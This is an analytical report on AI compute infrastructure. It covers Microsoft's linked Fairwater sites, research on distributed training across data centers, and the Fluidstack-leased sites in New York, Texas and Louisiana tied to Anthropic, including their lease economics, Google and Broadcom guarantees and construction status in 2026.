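Russinovich said that no other company had yet needed to train across several regions, because none had reached Microsoft's scale. Other companies had trained models across several data centers, though. Google did so for Gemini 1 Ultra, according to SemiAnalysis, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples. The distances between those data centers are not public, so his claim is hard to check. He may have been right about long distances, since Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four neighbouring buildings for the later Gemini 2.5.

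The published test most like Fairwater is a 2025 test by NVIDIA. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. The divided system ran at more than 96% of the original speed, with the GPUs reaching 49% of their theoretical peak, down from 51% in the single data center. NVIDIA achieved this by combining updates within each site first and sending them in small pieces during the calculation.

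A loss of 4% is small enough to make linked sites worthwhile if the alternative is waiting years for power. But the test used about 1% as many GPUs as Atlanta had by mid-2026. With far more GPUs working on a batch of similar size, each step would be much shorter, leaving less time to overlap the exchange with computation. The test makes Microsoft's plan plausible but doesn't show that it works at full scale. NVIDIA sells the chips and networking equipment, so it had an interest in a good result.

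Google has tried to avoid the need for a fast link. In its earlier method, DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before sharing its progress, but the sites have to wait for each other when they share. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed most of this waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 fragments and sent one at each step, so each was shared once every 24 steps. A central program collects the fragments from whichever sites are ready, averages them and sends the result back while the sites keep training. A site that has broken down or fallen behind rejoins later.

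*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that this reduced the required connection speed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second in a simulation with eight data centers. The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed on the same connections. One drawback is that the copies of the model are never quite identical, which could make the finished model worse. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was slightly lower with the new method (64.1%) than with conventional training (64.4%).

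The method also reduces the computing time lost to hardware failures, which become more frequent as sites get bigger. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system in which each chip fails about once a year, a deliberately high rate. With 300,000 chips, about as many as in Atlanta, one fails about every two minutes. Conventional training that can continue with fewer chips did useful work 80% of the time. Dividing the chips into two independent groups raised this to 88%, and eight groups raised it to 96%. Two linked sites could therefore be more productive than a single site with the same total number of chips, provided that each can keep training without the other.

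The main doubt about these results is whether they apply to much larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method compared better with conventional training as models grew, which is encouraging. But they compared the two methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Microsoft intends Fairwater for models with hundreds of trillions, more than ten thousand times as many.

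Other researchers divide the model itself, putting some of its layers at one site and the rest at another. The sites pass intermediate results back and forth, and need careful scheduling to stay busy while they wait. *CrossPipe* (2025) presents a way to calculate schedules that account for the delay between sites. *GeoPipe* (2025) reports a working system with 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. The system was designed for shared lines, and the paper describes dedicated high-capacity networks between data centers as impractical. That is surely true for most organisations, but Microsoft built such a network, and by Epoch AI's prices the fiber is a minor expense for a company already spending tens of billions of dollars on the sites.

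It is unclear whether Microsoft or OpenAI has trained any named model across both Fairwater sites. Microsoft named none in its announcement, and in its July 2026 entries Epoch AI describes each site only as likely to provide training compute for OpenAI. Since the first Wisconsin building began operating in April 2026, a model that used both sites at full scale is unlikely to have been finished before mid-2026.

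The link is useful even if nobody ever trains a model this way. Besides the initial training, developing a model now includes work such as having it attempt many problems, reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and generating artificial training data. Machines in different places can do much of this independently and send back the results, which requires far less communication than averaging updates at every step. Microsoft said it wanted to move such jobs among its sites to keep the GPUs busy. This is easier than making the sites work as a single supercomputer, and it may account for much of the network's traffic.

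### Capacity in 2026 and plans for 2028

Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta campus had 321 MW of IT power when it opened and 636 MW from June 2026, when a second pair of buildings began operating. That is equivalent to 769,000 H100s. Workers were constructing two more buildings on the campus in May, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

When it opened, the Atlanta site was the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and its original training took 90 to 100 days.

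The Wisconsin site had one working building in July 2026, which Epoch AI estimates had 369 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 446,000 H100s. CRN had reported 337.6 MW for the site. If that was IT power, the two figures are within 10%. If it included cooling, Epoch AI's estimate is about 30% too high, which is still within its usual margin of error. CRN also reported that Microsoft had spent $3.3 billion on the site, while Epoch AI estimates $14.0 billion. CRN's figure probably excludes the chips, because Epoch AI's flat rate for land, construction and utilities alone would give $4.4 billion.

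Together, the two sites had about 1,005 MW, slightly less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the largest single campus, where Anthropic trains its models. So far, linking the sites has not given Microsoft more power than a single campus can have.

That could change if Wisconsin grows as planned. In July 2026 Epoch AI projected 737 MW there in February 2027, when a second building would open, and 2,263 MW in May 2028, after nine more had opened. Its November ranking lists Wisconsin as the largest planned AI data center it tracks, ahead of New Carlisle and a 1,750 MW OpenAI site in New Mexico. Epoch AI expects computing capacity to grow even faster than power, to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, because it assumes the later buildings will hold chips with about twice the output per megawatt.

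The 2028 date now looks too early. Epoch AI based it on a plan for nine buildings and assumed that construction would take two years from May 2026, when workers were preparing the ground. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported that Microsoft replaced that plan in October with one for seven larger buildings. Total floor space rose from 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet, so Microsoft does not appear to be scaling back, and it said the new layout would let it build faster. But its statement implied that it had not yet started constructing these buildings. If construction took two years from October 2026, it would finish in late 2028, and a local official expected the plans to change again.

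The schedule for the second building is also uncertain. Casey reported that Microsoft's second data center in Mount Pleasant would be finished in 2028, at least ten months after the date in Epoch AI's forecast. But Casey and Epoch AI may be describing different buildings. Epoch AI saw an almost complete shell in May 2026, whereas *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reported in June that construction of the second data center was only starting. Wisconsin will overtake Atlanta if Epoch AI's second building opens in early 2027, but Atlanta will remain the larger of the two for at least another year if it opens in 2028.

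## The leases behind the Texas and New York sites, August to December 2025

When Anthropic announced its plan on 12 November 2025, Fluidstack had already leased about 700 MW of data center capacity at three sites in New York and Texas. It had signed the leases since August with two bitcoin mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, and agreed to pay more than $19 billion in rent. The leased capacity is about half of the 1.3 GW that $50 billion would buy if it also covered the chips. Anthropic did not name the sites, but there is good evidence that it uses two of them and weaker evidence that it uses the third.

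### Three sites in New York and Texas

The largest is Lake Mariner in Barker, New York, a former coal plant where TeraWulf mines bitcoin. In August 2025 Fluidstack leased two planned buildings there for ten years. Converge Digest reported that they would provide more than 200 MW of IT power for about $3.7 billion in rent, and that nobody else could lease a third building for 30 days. On 18 August TeraWulf (2025) announced that Fluidstack had leased the third building too, adding 160 MW. The three leases total about 360 MW and $6.7 billion over ten years, or $16 billion if Fluidstack uses its options to extend.

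Later figures for the same three buildings are slightly higher, at 378 MW from Epoch AI and 380 MW from Blockspace's *TeraWulf 2025 earnings*. Blockspace also lists a second tenant at Lake Mariner, Core42, with 60 MW, so not all of the campus's capacity is for Anthropic.

Cipher's site is Barber Lake in Colorado City, Texas. On 25 September, Cipher Mining (2025) announced a ten-year lease to Fluidstack for 168 MW of IT power, worth about $3 billion, and promised to deliver it by September 2026. On 20 November, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Cipher Mining (2025) added 39 MW to the lease for about $830 million, due by January 2027. Fluidstack then had the entire 300 MW site, with 207 MW for the computers and the rest for cooling and other needs.

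The third site is near Abernathy, Texas. On 28 October TeraWulf (2025) announced a joint venture with Fluidstack to build 168 MW there by the second half of 2026. TeraWulf held 51% until it sold its stake in July 2026. Fluidstack agreed to pay about $9.5 billion to rent the building for 25 years, so it was both the tenant and part-owner of the landlord. According to a footnote in the announcement, the lease can be shortened to 20 or 15 years.

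By the end of October, the leases for the three sites totaled $19.2 billion and 696 MW. Figures from Cooley, Fluidstack's law firm, agree with this. Its *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) puts the firm's lease deals for Fluidstack that year at more than $19 billion and nearly 700 MW.

### River Bend and the price of a megawatt

On 17 December Hut 8 (2025), another company with a background in bitcoin mining, leased 245 MW at River Bend in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, to Fluidstack. The 15-year lease is worth $7.0 billion. Hut 8 planned to finish the first data hall in the second quarter of 2027 and the others later that year. Fluidstack gained the right to make the first offer for another 1,000 MW if the site gets more power.

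The average rent is easy to work out:

$7.0 billion ÷ 15 years ÷ 245 MW ≈ $1.9 million per MW per year

Fluidstack will pay less than this at first, because the rent rises by 3% a year. If the whole $7.0 billion is rent of this kind, the first year's payment *R* satisfies

*R* × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.03 = $7.0 billion

which gives about $376 million, or $1.54 million per megawatt. By the fifteenth year the rent reaches $2.32 million per megawatt.

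| Site | Lease announced | IT power | Length | Total rent | Average rent per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | August 2025 | 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $1.86 million |
| Barber Lake, Texas | September and November 2025 | 207 MW | 10 years | $3.8 billion | $1.85 million |
| Abernathy, Texas | October 2025 | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $2.26 million |
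| River Bend, Louisiana | December 2025 | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million |

Abernathy looks expensive mainly because its lease is long and includes more years of rent increases. Cipher and TeraWulf did not say how fast rents rise at the other three sites, but the value of the extension options suggests roughly how fast. At Barber Lake, ten more years would raise the total from $3.8 billion to about $9.0 billion. The second decade would therefore bring in about 1.35 times as much as the first, almost exactly what 3% annual growth would produce. The figures for Lake Mariner imply growth of a little over 3%.

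If all four rents grow at 3%, Fluidstack's starting rent is nearly the same in each lease, between $1.54 million and $1.62 million per megawatt. At that growth rate, the shortest version of the Abernathy lease would be worth about $4.8 billion, half the headline figure.

The leases divide costs differently, however. River Bend has a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so Hut 8 expects to keep $6.9 billion of its $7.0 billion in rent. Cipher pays some of the running costs itself and expected to keep 80–85% of the rent from its first lease. In the first year, that leaves Hut 8 with about $1.5 million per megawatt and Cipher with about $1.3 million.

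River Bend probably costs more to build per megawatt than Barber Lake. Hut 8 planned to borrow up to 85% of River Bend's cost, and the law firm King & Spalding reports that Hut 8 later raised $3.25 billion of debt. If that was 85%, the project costs $15.6 million per megawatt. Cipher estimated $9–11 million per megawatt for the first part of Barber Lake. Some of Hut 8's debt may pay for interest during construction, which would make the difference in building costs smaller.

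### Why bitcoin miners became landlords

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to process transactions and earn new coins. Electricity is their largest running cost, so they looked for cheap power and obtained large grid connections before AI companies began competing for them. By 2025, a newcomer would have waited years for a connection of that size. Barber Lake already had live power and 587 acres of land around it, and Lake Mariner had two 345-kilovolt transmission lines.

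Epoch AI argues that the valuable parts of such a site are its power connection, permits, equipment already on order and construction team, so an empty field can't replace it. Fluidstack could also have sites built in parallel by leasing from several developers at once.

The miners' old buildings were worth much less to an AI company. All of these leases are for new data centers designed for dense, liquid-cooled machines, which is why the projects cost so much per megawatt.

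The miners stood to earn far more from the leases than from mining bitcoin. TeraWulf's revenue for all of 2025 was $168.5 million, while Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner averages $670 million a year. The rent is also fixed by contract, whereas mining income varies with the price of bitcoin.

Abernathy doesn't quite fit this explanation. Baxtel's *Fluidstack*, a directory entry on the site, reports that the joint venture leases the land from another developer, Aligned Data Centers, next to an existing substation. TeraWulf contributed money and experience with a similar project. River Bend was not an old mine either, but Hut 8 had secured 330 MW for it from the local utility, Entergy.

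### How Fluidstack came to lease the sites

Fluidstack is a London-based cloud company that used to rent out GPUs for short periods, often in small deals. Sacra's *Fluidstack becomes AI infrastructure originator* describes the TeraWulf leases as the company's move into decade-long contracts. By the end of October, Fluidstack had promised landlords more than 750 times the roughly $25 million it had raised from investors.

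Fluidstack was small, but it could sign these leases because Google backstopped them. In return, Google got a way to place its TPUs in buildings it didn't have to develop.

Fluidstack raised $830 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The lead investor was Situational Awareness, an AI fund backed by the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). Fluidstack wants to cut the construction time of large data centers from several years to about six months by assembling them from factory-made modules. Its job advertisements describe robots that weld and paint the modules, though they are better evidence of the company's ambitions than of what its factories can do now.

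Once all four sites are complete, Fluidstack will owe an average of about $1.9 billion a year in rent. Without payments from Anthropic, the new $830 million would cover only about five months of that.

### The evidence that Anthropic uses these sites

TeraWulf and Cipher did not name Anthropic when they announced their leases. TeraWulf described the eventual user of Abernathy only as a "global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models". Anthropic develops such models, but so do Google and several other companies, and the industry usually uses "hyperscale" for the largest cloud companies.

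The companies have confirmed little. Anthropic said it would build in Texas and New York with Fluidstack but did not name the sites. In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced, with Broadcom and Blackstone, financing for more than 1 GW of Anthropic's computing capacity at "Fluidstack-based sites" from mid-2026, again without naming them. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, named a Fluidstack subsidiary as a provider of data center development and operations and said its first dedicated facility opened in 2026. That date fits Lake Mariner, where Epoch AI believes the first building began operating in May.

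Hut 8 is developing the River Bend site, and Fluidstack will run the computers there for Anthropic, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Hut 8 and Anthropic may also jointly develop up to 1,050 MW elsewhere. River Bend is outside Texas and New York, the two states named in the November announcement, but Anthropic had said more sites would follow.

Identifying the other three sites depends on reporting and inference. The best early evidence is TD Cowen's count of leases for the third quarter of 2025, because CRE Daily listed Fluidstack's share of it as being for Anthropic. Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake that quarter total 528 MW, which is within the range implied by the count, so TD Cowen very probably counted these leases. Abernathy came too late for the count.

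The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that Anthropic would use its leased chips in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Epoch AI's study of the project's debt covers five data centers in the same four states, the four sites above and a later one in Indiana called Meridian Arc. But Barber Lake alone would explain the mention of Texas, so the report is little help in determining who uses Abernathy.

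Epoch AI's study treats all five as Anthropic's, but Epoch's database entry on Lake Mariner calls Anthropic only the likely user. The entry cites a TeraWulf press release, an article suggesting that Fluidstack would install TPUs there, and Anthropic's announcement. Together these make a good circumstantial case, but none directly identifies Anthropic as the site's user.

Abernathy's link to Anthropic is the least certain. In July 2026, Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic* still described Anthropic's use of the campus as a possibility and noted that TeraWulf had not commented. Fluidstack's president, César Maklary, had said in the original announcement that the partnership would support GPU clusters, but the chips financed for Anthropic are TPUs. He may have been using "GPU" loosely. Anthropic is still the most likely user, because Google's support for the lease suggests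 TPUs and the site's location and schedule match Anthropic's plan.

### Who pays whom

At Lake Mariner, for example, TeraWulf set up project companies to own the new buildings. These companies borrowed $3.2 billion from investors at 7.75% interest before the buildings were in operation. TeraWulf promised to fund the buildings' completion so that the investors would not be left with half-finished ones.

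When a building is ready, Fluidstack starts paying rent to the project company, which uses the money to pay the investors. Interest on the full debt is about $250 million a year, well below the average rent of $670 million. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and operating the machines.

Anthropic leases the chips separately. A company called AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy finished racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion to it in 2026. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

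At the three sites in New York and Texas, the size of Google's backstop almost exactly matches the debt:

| Site | Google's backstop | Debt on the site | Share of total rent covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | 48% |
| Barber Lake | $1.73 billion | $1.73 billion | 45% |
| Abernathy | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 14% |

Google therefore promised enough to repay the lenders, but less than the full rent the landlords expected. The first Lake Mariner guarantee, for $1.8 billion, equals about five years of average rent. *TeraWulf, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a summary of the company's discussion with investors, puts it at about six. At River Bend, however, Google guaranteed the lease payments for all 15 years. It could owe up to about $7 billion there, more than at the other three sites combined.

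Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in exchange for its early guarantees. TeraWulf granted warrants for 41 million shares with the first Lake Mariner leases and 32.5 million more with the third, together equal to about 14% of the company. Cipher granted warrants for about 24 million shares, or 5.4%. Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025) correctly called this a right to buy, while some reports described it as a stake that Google would receive outright.

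The warrants let Google profit if the miners' share prices rose, which its guarantees made more likely. TeraWulf issued no warrants for Abernathy, and Hut 8 announced none for River Bend. By then Google may have had enough reason to help without warrants, since it also benefits when more of its TPUs are used.

### What would happen if Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic stopped its payments once all the buildings were open, it would lose the use of the machines. Fluidstack would lose the income it needs for the rent but would still owe it to the landlords. Fluidstack could look for another AI company to take the space. If it didn't find one within a few months, it would probably default, and its shareholders could lose their investment.

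At Lake Mariner, Google would then have to either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Taking over the lease would give it a working data center that it could use for its own products. But Google's guarantee for each building begins only when that building's lease does, so if a building were never finished, the lenders would have to rely on TeraWulf.

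A termination payment would protect the lenders better than the landlord. TeraWulf would own buildings with little or no debt, but it would have to find a new tenant at the market rent at that time. Up to $3.5 billion of the expected rent at Lake Mariner would have no guarantee from Google. Hut 8 is safer because Google's guarantee covers the rent for the full term.

For the chips, the stronger company is Broadcom, which could take over Anthropic's lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale would first repay the holders of $30 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall on that debt. The remaining $4.5 billion is junior debt, which is repaid last and doesn't have Broadcom's protection. Investors wanted 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest part of the senior debt.

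For example, if Anthropic still owed $20 billion on the senior debt and $3 billion on the junior debt, and the racks sold for $12 billion, the senior lenders would receive all the proceeds and another $8 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would receive nothing from the sale.

Quartz (2026) reports that Broadcom must cover the full balance of the senior debt, while Epoch AI cites a reported maximum of $29 billion. Both could be right, because Anthropic will probably have repaid some of the debt before the last racks arrive.

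The collateral offers less protection because its value, like Anthropic's ability to pay, depends on demand for AI. Other AI companies might take over the buildings and the TPUs if Anthropic failed because of its own mistakes. But if it failed because demand for AI had collapsed, there would be few buyers for either, and Google and Broadcom would both have to pay while their own AI businesses were suffering.

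Fluidstack could also lose money even if Anthropic never defaults. Anthropic's chip lease lasts five years, but Fluidstack's building leases last 10 to 25. Unless Anthropic has promised to keep the buildings for just as long, Fluidstack will have to persuade it to install new chips or find another customer.

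## What was built and running by December 2026

Anthropic had said its new data centers would come online throughout 2026. The first building it probably uses started up in New York in May. By early November, about 126 MW of IT power was live there, and another 168 MW had probably opened in Texas. Together, these are less than a quarter of the 1.3 GW that $50 billion would buy if it also covered the chips.

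### Lake Mariner, building by building

TeraWulf is constructing three buildings, CB3, CB4 and CB5, for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner. According to Epoch AI, land clearing for CB3 began on 11 June 2025, two months before Fluidstack signed its lease. By 2 March 2026, CB3 had a complete shell and its cooling equipment. CB4 had 17 cooling units on its roof but an unfinished shell, and CB5 was still at the foundation stage.

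A drone video that Epoch AI commissioned showed several of CB3's cooling units running on 8 May, eleven months after land clearing began. TeraWulf had predicted mid-May. Epoch AI therefore counts the building as operational from May, with 42 MW of IT power.

The fans can run before anyone uses the computers, because a data center opens in stages. The developer connects the power and tests the cooling, the tenant installs and tests its racks, and the rent starts once the landlord has handed over the space in the agreed condition. The CB3 lease began on 13 July, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). The chips probably came into use closer to that date than to May, because Apollo announced the loans for them only on 9 June and expected the first chips to be deployed in the middle of the year.

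The estimate of 42 MW is well supported. TeraWulf collected rent on 102 MW at Lake Mariner in the third quarter. Its other tenant there, Core42, uses 60 MW (Miller, 2026, *TeraWulf Shifts Focus from Bitcoin Mining to AI Infrastructure*), which leaves 42 MW for Fluidstack.

The record for CB4 is less reliable. In August Epoch AI projected that the whole building would be running by 31 October, bringing the site to 210 MW. On that day Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) listed the increase as if it had happened. But software generates that log from the group's dataset, and the newest satellite image in the Lake Mariner entry is from July, so the entry was almost certainly the old forecast reaching its date. TeraWulf told investors in November that only two of CB4's four data halls had power and working tenant equipment. If the halls are the same size, each has 42 MW:

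42 MW in CB3 + 2 × 42 MW in CB4 = 126 MW

TeraWulf expected to start collecting rent on those two halls shortly and to bring the other two online before the end of the year.

| Building | IT power | TeraWulf's forecast in February 2026 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB3 | 42 MW | Mid-May 2026 | Lease began 13 July |
| CB4 | 168 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Half live, the rest due by the end of December |
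| CB5 | 168 MW | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Due by the end of March 2027 |

Epoch AI had already called TeraWulf's date for CB5 optimistic and added three months to it, based on how long CB4 was taking and on other projects, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene. TeraWulf has since moved its forecast to Epoch AI's date.

### Barber Lake and Abernathy

In Texas, Cipher had promised Fluidstack the first 168 MW at Barber Lake by September 2026 and the remaining 39 MW by January 2027. Fluidstack had moved into part of the site by early August, according to The Energy Mag's *Cipher Digital Secures 900 MW Texas Site Option*. Under this arrangement, which builders call beneficial use, the tenant starts working in finished areas while construction continues elsewhere. StatementDog's *Cipher Digital Inc (CIFR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of Cipher's discussion with investors, says the company had bought all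 the equipment for the first phase and still planned to hand over the 168 MW in September and start collecting rent in October.

Whether Cipher met that date is less clear. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the company earned its first data center rent in the third quarter. Payments from Barber Lake were not due until after the quarter ended, so that rent probably came from another site, Black Pearl, which had opened two months early.

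The best sign that Barber Lake was going well is that its lease doubled from 10 years to 20, because a tenant whose building was badly late would have been less likely to agree to that. 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026) puts the new lease's total value at about $9.1 billion. The original lease was worth about $9.0 billion with all its extensions, so the new deal appears to add years but little or no capacity. Given the early occupancy and the longer lease, the first 168 MW was probably running by December.

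Much less is known about Abernathy, the other Texas site. In October 2025, TeraWulf expected to deliver the site's 168 MW in the second half of 2026. On 6 July 2026, TeraWulf (2026) announced that it would sell its share of the joint venture, by then 50.1%, to a group of investors led by Fluidstack. TeraWulf had invested about $450 million. The price was $530 million, in three installments ending in April 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*. TeraWulf gained about 18% in less than a year.

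TeraWulf said it wanted to simplify its accounts and put the money from the sale into sites it owned outright. On the same day, it announced its lease with Anthropic for 401 MW in Kentucky, where it has no partner to share the rental income with. The sale probably changed little on the construction site, because TeraWulf described Fluidstack as already leading the project. But it changed the lenders' risks, because Fluidstack and its partners will own the company to which Fluidstack owes rent. The lenders can no longer count on a landlord with separate finances, so Google's guarantee of the debt matters more.

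The sale also made Abernathy harder to track, because TeraWulf is publicly listed and reports to shareholders every quarter, while Fluidstack is private. TeraWulf repeated the site's size in its July statement but gave no opening date. That omission is only weak evidence of a delay, since a company leaving a project has little reason to make promises about it. Abernathy may have opened on time, but there is no good evidence that any of it was running by December.

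Anthropic's share prospectus says a dedicated facility opened in 2026. It was the first under Anthropic Direct, an approach in which the company leases chips itself and places them in data centers run by partners. Lake Mariner is the most likely site, because CB3's lease had begun by mid-July, while Fluidstack had only partly occupied Barber Lake by early August. It could still be Barber Lake if the first machines there started running before those in CB3. Amazon's much larger site at New Carlisle doesn't qualify, since Anthropic uses it as a cloud customer.

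### The chips and their owner

The TPUs at Lake Mariner are probably Google's seventh generation. Epoch AI estimates that CB3 holds 25,100 of them, equivalent to 59,000 H100s, or about 2.3 H100s per TPU. Each TPU needs 1.7 kW, including its share of the servers and network. At the same ratios, the 126 MW that was live in early November would support about 75,000 TPUs, or 177,000 H100-equivalents. All three buildings together would hold about 226,000 TPUs.

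Nobody outside the companies has counted the chips. Epoch AI calculated the number from the power supply, so its figure would be wrong if the halls were partly empty or held a different kind of chip than it assumed.

In early November, Lake Mariner had about 12% of New Carlisle's power but 22% of its computing capacity, because Lake Mariner's TPUs do more work per watt than New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and, in its log of updates, at 818,000 H100-equivalents.

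Anthropic doesn't own these TPUs. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to buy 400,000 of them from Broadcom, but by June 2026 the buyer was AI XPV Platform, the leasing company that Broadcom had set up with Apollo and Blackstone.

Keeping the racks in a separate company makes the risk easier to judge. Investors in AI XPV Platform don't have to assess all of Broadcom's or Anthropic's business in detail. They need to know whether Anthropic will pay, what the racks would sell for if it didn't, and how much Broadcom would add. Epoch AI traced the $34.5 billion of debt to three groups of investors:

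| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Protected by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | First, with A2 | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First, with A1 | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B gives a rough estimate of what Broadcom's promise is worth, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. The true value must be lower, because part of the gap compensates the B investors for being repaid last. Some investors still lent billions of dollars through the B debt, with only Anthropic's payments and the value of used chips to rely on.

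The interest rates also allow an estimate of what Anthropic pays for the chips. Suppose that its lease payments repay the whole debt in five equal annual installments, at an average rate of about 6%:

$34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion a year

Fluidstack's rent for the sites in New York, Texas and Louisiana averages about $1.9 billion a year, so the chips would cost about four times as much as the buildings. Anthropic would pay less if the lenders expect to recover some of their money by selling the racks after the lease ends.

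Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found this debt spread across the filings of Google, Broadcom, Apollo and Athene, Apollo's retirement savings business. Broadcom's filing about the guarantee names the beneficiary only as "a customer", although its press release identifies Anthropic. Athene's involvement suggests that some of the money comes from people's retirement savings.

Broadcom's exposure rises as the lenders release money for new racks and falls as Anthropic pays. If the roughly 16 stages of lending were equal, each would provide about $2.2 billion. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, that would equip 83 MW, or two of CB4's halls.

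At the same rate, equipment for the 294 MW that was probably live in early November would cost $7.6 billion, less than a quarter of the total debt. The lenders may have paid out more, because racks arrive before a hall opens. They expect to have lent about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, enough to equip 920 MW. That is more than the New York and Texas sites can hold, so unless the racks cost more than Epoch AI assumes, some must be for Louisiana or Indiana.

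The full $34.5 billion in debt would equip about 1.33 GW, slightly less than the five data centers in Epoch AI's study can power. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $25,000 per purchased TPU, the debt would buy almost 1.4 million chips, which would need 2.3 GW, far more than those data centers can power. Either the chips cost more than SemiAnalysis estimated, or the loans also pay for a lot of other equipment.

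Broadcom and its partners intend to repeat the arrangement. They designed AI XPV Platform to support more than 20 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If every gigawatt needed as much debt as the first deal, borrowing could reach $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to decide how much of it to guarantee.

### How much of the project was running

The three likely sites in New York and Texas will have 753 MW of IT power when complete. That is about 58% of the IT power $50 billion would buy if it also covered the chips.

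| Site | Planned IT power | Probably live in early November 2026 | Likely by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | 126 MW | 210 MW |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | 168 MW | 168 MW |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | Unknown | 0–168 MW |
| Total | 753 MW | At least 294 MW | 378–546 MW |

The November figure for Lake Mariner is the most reliable because it comes from the landlord's report to its shareholders. The Barber Lake figure assumes that Cipher kept to the schedule it gave in August. If Cipher fell behind, the total in early November could have been as low as 126 MW plus whatever Fluidstack was using in the finished part of Barber Lake.

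By the end of 2026, Anthropic will probably have between 29% and 42% of the 1.3 GW. Reaching the full amount depends on River Bend in Louisiana and Meridian Arc in Indiana, which add 675 MW and bring the total to 1,428 MW. But River Bend's first hall isn't due until the second quarter of 2027.

Anthropic only loosely kept its promise of new capacity "throughout 2026." It did get new capacity that year, very probably in both of the states it had named, but nothing opened in the first four months, and most of what did open came after August. The schedule was too optimistic, since the program's largest buildings were still under construction in the summer. Anthropic had not set a target in megawatts for the year.

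### Why buildings open late

Lake Mariner and Barber Lake largely avoided the wait for a grid connection, a common cause of delay. CB3 took only 13 months from land clearing to the first rent.

Late equipment can also delay a data center. Generators, transformers and large chillers can take many months to arrive, and a finished hall can't operate without them. In July 2026 CB4 was mostly complete, but workers were still installing the row of backup generators along its east side. CB5 had a finished shell, half of its rooftop cooling and no visible generators. Slow deliveries would explain why both buildings slipped by about a quarter, but a shortage of electricians and pipefitters would look much the same in overhead images. Cipher had bought everything for Barber Lake's first phase by August, which removed one of these risks there.

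Size also affects the schedule. CB4 has four times the power of CB3, and TeraWulf was fitting it out while CB5 went up beside it. Dividing a large building into halls reduces the effect of a delay, because the tenant can use one hall while electricians finish the next, so half of CB4 was live in November even though the building as a whole was late.

Designs can also change after a lease is signed. AI chips change faster than buildings, so a developer may commit to a fixed rent and deadline before knowing exactly how much cooling and power each rack will need. Cipher's chief executive, Tyler Page, told investors in November that the company now settles the design before signing the lease. He was answering a question about rising construction costs across the industry. Cipher had just issued $850 million of convertible notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares, in connection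 with the Barber Lake extension.

TeraWulf hired the engineering company Fluor for its Kentucky site under a contract with safeguards on cost and schedule. By November it had about 90% of the drawings and had secured more than 80% of the equipment with long delivery times, but its completion date for the site had moved from early 2028 to the second quarter of that year.

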